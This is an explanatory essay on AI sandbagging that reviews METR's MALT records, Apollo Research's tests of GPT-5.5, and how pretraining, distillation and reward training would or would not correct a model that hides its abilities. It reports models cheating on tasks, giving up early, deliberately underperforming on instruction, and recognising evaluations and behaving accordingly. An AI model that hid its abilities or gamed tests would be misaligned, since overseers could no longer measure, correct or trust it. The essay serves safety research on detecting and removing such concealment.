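METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a dataset called MALT with 10,919 records of 21 models working on software and research tasks. METR searched existing records for suspicious behaviour and confirmed what it found by reading them. It also instructed models to misbehave to get clear examples.

| Behaviour in MALT | Number of records |
|---|---|
| Cheating or ignoring the task's constraints, without instructions to do so | 103 |
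| Giving up with ample resources left, without instructions to do so | 32 |
| Behaviour resembling sandbagging, on instruction | 1,505 |

METR looked for natural cases of sandbagging and found none. The closest were 32 cases in which models gave up. In one, a model said it couldn't train a classifier to the required 90% accuracy and stopped after using about half its token allowance, although people and other models had completed the task. METR warns that a model may give up for harmless reasons. Reward training could produce this behaviour if it makes a fallback worthwhile, but METR didn't trace the cause.

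We can't infer from the counts how common each behaviour is, and finding no sandbagging is only weak evidence that there was none. METR often found cheating by looking for unusual scores and for words such as "hack", and neither method would reliably catch a deliberate failure that looked plausible. Some sandbagging may leave no trace in a record. Automated monitors needed access to a model's written reasoning to detect instructed sandbagging well, but that access made little difference for cheating, which shows up in the code.

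Tests that give a model a reason to underperform have produced clearer results. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 includes results from Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. Apollo reported that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model it had evaluated that didn't sandbag on any of one group of tasks, which implies that each OpenAI model it had tested before, including those from 2025, sandbagged on at least one. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% on a task that gave it an incentive to score below 50%.

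Apollo found this hard to interpret. The model clearly expressed awareness that this might be a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples with the incentive and in none of those without it. In some samples, it explicitly called the task a test for sandbagging or deception. The model may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have recognised what the testers were looking for and behaved accordingly. A version of the task that the model doesn't recognise as a test could help separate these explanations.

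The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 tried to work out what one of Apollo's sandbagging tests was measuring, and was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples where it tried. A model that adapts its behaviour to a wrong guess about the test might score too high or too low, so its score is weak evidence of either its ability or its usual behaviour.

METR (2026) also detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring differs from sandbagging because it makes a model look more capable than it is. We would also expect reward training to encourage such exploits if flaws in the training rewards let a model earn points without doing the task.

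None of these reports traces underperformance to reward training. The finished models had been through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and often several kinds of reward training, and testing only the finished model can't separate their effects. A model's sandbagging could come from a reward, from text about AI systems that fail their tests, or from a general habit of following whatever incentive the prompt describes. To separate these causes, a developer could save copies of one model before and after each stage of training and give them the same questions, with and without a reason to do badly. If a gap in scores between the two conditions first appeared during reward training, the developer could repeat that stage with different rewards to see which caused it.

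## Which training methods between dense prediction and sparse reward keep the penalty?

Pretraining has two properties that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks. It scores every token, so it can correct the model before a whole answer succeeds. It also scores text that the model didn't write, so the model can't avoid a correction by writing something else. Some training methods have only one of these properties, and some use recorded text for one part of an output and the model's own text for another.

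Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* classifies training as on-policy if the model writes the text it is scored on, and off-policy if the text comes from elsewhere. The table also lists what each method needs before it can correct concealment.

| Method | Source of the scored text | What gets a score | What a correction requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | people or other models | every token | text that shows the ability |
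| On-policy distillation | the model itself | every token | a teacher model that shows the ability where the model goes |
| Reinforcement learning | the model itself | the whole answer | occasional success |
| Reinforcement learning during pretraining | recorded text for the target, the model for the reasoning | the prediction | some sampled reasoning that improves the prediction |

### Demonstrations first, then rewards

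Developers often fine-tune a model on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. This order matters a lot for a concealing model, because demonstrations are most effective in the cases where rewards have very little effect.

Even poor demonstrations can prepare a model to learn from a reward, provided they are right often enough. Suppose a model gives the right answer, A, a probability of one in a million, and the only available demonstrator names A 5% of the time. If training adjusts the logits of the two possible answers directly, with the step size of 0.1 used earlier, about 1,100 steps of fine-tuning on the demonstrations raise the model's probability for A to 0.025. Groups of 64 attempts then contain at least one success about 80% of the time. From there, training with a reward for A takes only about 230 more steps to raise the probability to 0.5. Training with the reward alone would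 have taken about 5 million.

Developers most need fine-tuning on demonstrations followed by training on reward when they can neither produce nor reliably recognise the model's best work. Ryd, Bartsch, Stastny, Benton and Hebbar studied this case in 2026, using weak supervision to remove sandbagging. A weak supervisor limits the two stages differently. In fine-tuning, the demonstrations can only show what the supervisor can do. Fine-tuning Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models on a weaker model's answers recovered only part of their hidden ability, but that may be enough for reward training to build on.

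In the reward stage, the grader has to tell better answers from worse ones. If it accepts the correct answer, A, 60% of the time and the wrong answer 50% of the time, the average push towards A is a tenth of what a perfect grader would give. If it prefers the wrong answer, even slightly, reinforcement learning undoes what the demonstrations achieved. Neither stage corrects a model that can tell training from real use and conceals its capabilities only in real use.

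### A teacher that scores the model's own tokens

In on-policy distillation, the model in training, called the student, writes an answer, and a teacher model gives a probability to each token the student could have written at each position. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. If the student gives token v a probability of p(v) and the teacher gives it t(v), the loss at one position is

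KL(p‖t) = Σᵥ p(v) ln [p(v)/t(v)].

This is the reverse KL, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from earlier with the two distributions swapped. The prediction loss weights each token by how often it appears in the text, whereas the reverse KL weights it by how often the student would write it. A token that the student almost never writes therefore adds very little to the loss.

With two possible answers, differentiating the loss gives an upward push on A's logit of

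p(1 − p) [ln (t/(1 − t)) − ln (p/(1 − p))],

where p and t are now the probabilities of A. The factor p(1 − p) is the one that weakened the reward. The table compares the push from text that gives A 90% of the time, from a teacher that gives A a probability of 0.9, and from a reward of 1 for A.

| Student's probability for A | Recorded text | Teacher | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
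| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.0091 | 0.0010 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.000016 | 0.000001 |

The teacher corrects mild concealment very well. But at p = 0.001 its push is only nine times as strong as the reward's and about a hundred times weaker than that of recorded text, even though the loss there is 2.29 nats. So a dense signal alone doesn't restore the strong correction of pretraining. In a note on its method, Thinking Machines Lab similarly says that supervised fine-tuning can add tokens the student would never have written, and that the reverse KL then selects among what the student already writes.

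The student can also keep this loss low by dropping some of what the teacher does. *Muted Distillation* (2026) says that the reverse KL penalises a student for giving probability to tokens the teacher avoids, but not for abandoning alternatives the teacher would use. The second claim is slightly too strong. If the teacher begins half its answers with a solution and half with "I'm not sure", a student that always writes "I'm not sure" has a loss of 0.69 nats at that point. That is the maximum penalty for dropping the solution, whereas the prediction loss on the teacher's own answers would grow without limit as the student's probability of beginning with a solution approached zero.

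Calculating the loss over a whole vocabulary takes a lot of compute. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), the most common shortcut scores only the token the student wrote, by ln t(v) − ln p(v). This gives the right gradient on average, but when the student gives A a probability of 0.001, about three-quarters of the push towards A comes from the one case in a thousand in which the student writes A. Another shortcut keeps only the student's most likely tokens, perhaps 16 of them, so it leaves out any hidden answer that ranks lower.

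Distillation still has a large advantage over rewards when a model spreads its concealment over a long answer. If the student gives each of 100 correct steps a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.99, every step gets a push of about 0.22, but the student would almost never get all 100 steps right and earn a reward for the finished solution.

### Up to the teacher's level, where the student goes

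The loss is zero when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so it corrects concealment only if the teacher doesn't conceal the same thing. If the teacher gives A a probability of 0.3, a student that gives it 0.95 gets a push of −0.18, which lowers its probability of A. Training then hides an ability the student had been showing, as the homework forum did. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low loss always means behaviour that is likely under the teacher, but that behaviour can include concealment.

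The teacher also scores each token given the text the student has already written. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and ignores melting. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly, penalises the tokens that begin the misleading phrases but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the preceding text. For a concealing model, most of the penalty would likewise fall on the few tokens where it departs from a good answer. If it opens by saying that it can't solve the problem, the teacher may well predict an apology next and so barely penalise one.

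Unlike demonstrations, on-policy distillation covers contexts written by the model itself. Redwood Research feared that a model might use its own writing as a cue to underperform.

In Thinking Machines Lab's version, as in pretraining, training gives no credit for steering the answer towards easier tokens later. Each token's score depends only on its immediate match with the teacher, so a student can't earn a better score by failing now, whereas it could in the placement test described earlier. Counting later tokens would be more correct mathematically, but Thinking Machines Lab found that it didn't improve performance.

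On-policy distillation takes little compute when it works. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen3 team, who used 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on a set of AIME problems from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in about 1,800 GPU hours.

On-policy distillation doesn't always work. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared seven student-teacher pairs on mathematics and code over 200 updates. With five teachers that were larger than their students, the students closed between 13.0% and 47.5% of the accuracy gap. With two teachers made by giving the student more reinforcement learning, they closed 70.7% and 77.4%. With the larger teachers, the measured learning signal fell roughly tenfold while over 60% of the loss remained. Fine-tuning the student on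 the teacher's answers first didn't help in the two cases they tested.

Zhao and colleagues don't claim to know why the signal weakens, and none of their students was sandbagging. The comparison is still encouraging for elicitation, because a concealing model needs to learn only what a version of itself without the concealment would do, and a teacher like that would probably be close to the student. Password-locked models would allow a direct test, since the model with the password could teach the same model without it, but nobody has such a teacher for naturally occurring sandbagging.

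### Rewards for predicting recorded text

Reinforcement learning can also take its reward from the text itself. *Diversity or Precision?* treats each token as a one-step episode, in which ordinary pretraining amounts to a reward of 1/p for choosing the recorded token, where p is the model's probability of choosing it. The factor 1/p cancels that probability, so the average gradient on the token's logit is 1 − p, instead of the p(1 − p) that a fixed reward of 1 would give.

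The paper then varies the reward, raising 1/p to the power (1 − p)^β, and trains models with up to 20 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. A β of −0.25, which makes predictions more concentrated, gave better results after reinforcement learning than a β of 0.5, which keeps them more spread out. Neither setting changes the correction for concealment much. At p = 0.001, a β of 0.5 reduces the correction by less than 1%, because the exponent is still almost 1.

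Removing the factor has a much larger effect. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have a model write out its reasoning about what comes next in a text and then state a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the recorded continuation and 0 otherwise. They started with a 14-billion-weight model that could already reason and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, skipping tokens that were easy to predict.

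| Method | Accuracy on easier tokens (%) | Accuracy on the hardest tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting directly | 41.60 | 20.43 |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.41 |
| After reinforcement pre-training, reasoning first | 45.11 | 23.75 |

The middle row shows how sparse the reward was at the start. With the training prompt, the original model predicted correctly at least once in eight attempts at only 8.5% of the positions tested. It would have learned nothing from the other positions, even though the correct token was in the text every time. Recorded text works well for grading predictions, but exploration is still a problem when the model has to find the answer by sampling.

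A reward for exact matches also changes which prediction is best. On the homework forum, where 30% of pupils name the right gas, a model that gives it a probability of 0.3 minimises the prediction loss but gets an average reward of 0.58. A model that always names the wrong gas gets 0.7, so this reward favours hiding the right answer completely.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, keep the logarithm. Their model writes a piece of reasoning c before a recorded token w, and the reasoning earns

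ln p(w | context, c) − ln p̄(w | context),

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated average of the same model that predicts without reasoning. On average, this reward equals the reduction in prediction loss that the reasoning brings. The model samples 16 pieces of reasoning for a token and learns from how their rewards differ. Suppose one of them raises the probability of the recorded token from 0.001 to 0.01, while the rest leave it unchanged. Its reward is 2.3 nats higher, so training reinforces it. Under an exact-match reward, the same reasoning would still fail 99% of the time.

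But the training adjusts only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens and includes no ordinary prediction loss. If a mechanism suppresses the right answer whatever the model writes beforehand, all 16 rewards are equally low and training doesn't correct the mechanism. The reward also doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains. A model could reason about whether to hide something, and training would reinforce that reasoning as long as the prediction came out well.

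The method raised a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 base model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while continued pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After identical later training, the two versions scored 42.5% and 39.9% respectively. The effect on a 12-billion-weight NVIDIA model was much larger at first, 61.3% against 42.8%, but later training cut the lead from 18.5 points to 2.8. Much of the early gain may therefore have been ability that ordinary fine-tuning and rewards would have brought out anyway.

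Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared their method with exact-match rewards. Theirs averaged 43.4% against 41.7% with the same amount of text, and 42.9% against 35.7% with the same computation. They applied the reward to only one token per document, so it was far from replacing pretraining in these experiments.

Later variants use prediction targets longer than a single token. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) rewards a model for predicting the next segment of a text, and *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) compares several generated tokens with the true continuation, using similarity as one measure. A longer target shows more of an ability but is harder to grade exactly. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) objects that ordinary text often has many valid continuations, so a reward for matching the recorded one is only a proxy for good reasoning.

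### What developers disclose

All of these methods come on top of ordinary pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports pretraining the smaller model on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. DeepSeek then trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each by supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Its previous model also had a later stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, which DeepSeek replaced entirely for V4 with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. It calculated the distillation loss over the full vocabulary because shortcuts made training less stable.

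Other developers describe similar procedures. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with on-policy distillation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists with the distillation loss as the only objective, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists and a final stage with the task rewards switched off. According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash's training combines the teacher's score for each token with a reward for the outcome.

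Distillation ends the student's training with a dense signal, but its teachers learned their skills largely from sparse rewards. If the original model concealed an ability throughout a specialist's reinforcement learning, the specialist wouldn't show it either, and distillation would give the student no reason to reveal it. The same applies when an earlier version of the student serves as a teacher. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used such a teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra in areas that no specialist covered, to keep the model from forgetting what it knew. This teacher would preserve concealment in those areas as well as it preserves knowledge.

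It is hard to work out from these accounts what share of training each method makes up, because developers measure pretraining in tokens of text and reinforcement learning in sampled answers or GPU hours. Most of the detailed accounts come from developers who release their models' weights, so they may not be representative of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Reinforcement learning during pretraining seems the least established of these methods, because the main experiments added it to a model that had finished, or nearly finished, pretraining.

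### What a base model's record shows about the finished model

DeepSeek also reported that its larger base model scored 64.5% on a set of mathematical problems when the prompt contained four worked examples, which make it likely that a competent author wrote the text. This is good evidence that the model had the ability before reward training began. If the finished model later failed on such problems, a lack of ability in the base model would not explain the failure.

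But the model might have forgotten the skill. *Branch and Consolidate* notes that distillation towards new teachers can erode what a student already knows. The test described at the start, brief fine-tuning on examples that can't teach the skill, could help distinguish forgetting from concealment.

A record of good scores is much weaker evidence of how the finished model will *behave*. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) treats later training as reweighting the base model's outputs according to an estimated reward. If the base model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the reward multiplies the odds against it by 150, the finished model gives it 1% of the time. The base model's low prediction loss doesn't prevent this, because the later stages no longer apply that loss. Poor scores are no more informative, because reward training may add abilities or make rare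 successes reliable.

The label "base model" is also becoming less exact. Many developers now end pretraining with a phase called mid-training, which uses more selective text, and DeepSeek added records of AI agents at work during this phase. *ReMiT* (2026) uses a model already trained by reinforcement learning to guide mid-training. That model gives more probability to words such as "First", "But" and "So", which often begin a step of reasoning. The resulting base model still learns to predict text, but its behaviour partly reflects the rewards used to train the earlier model. A tester would need a copy saved before mid-training to see what prediction alone produced.
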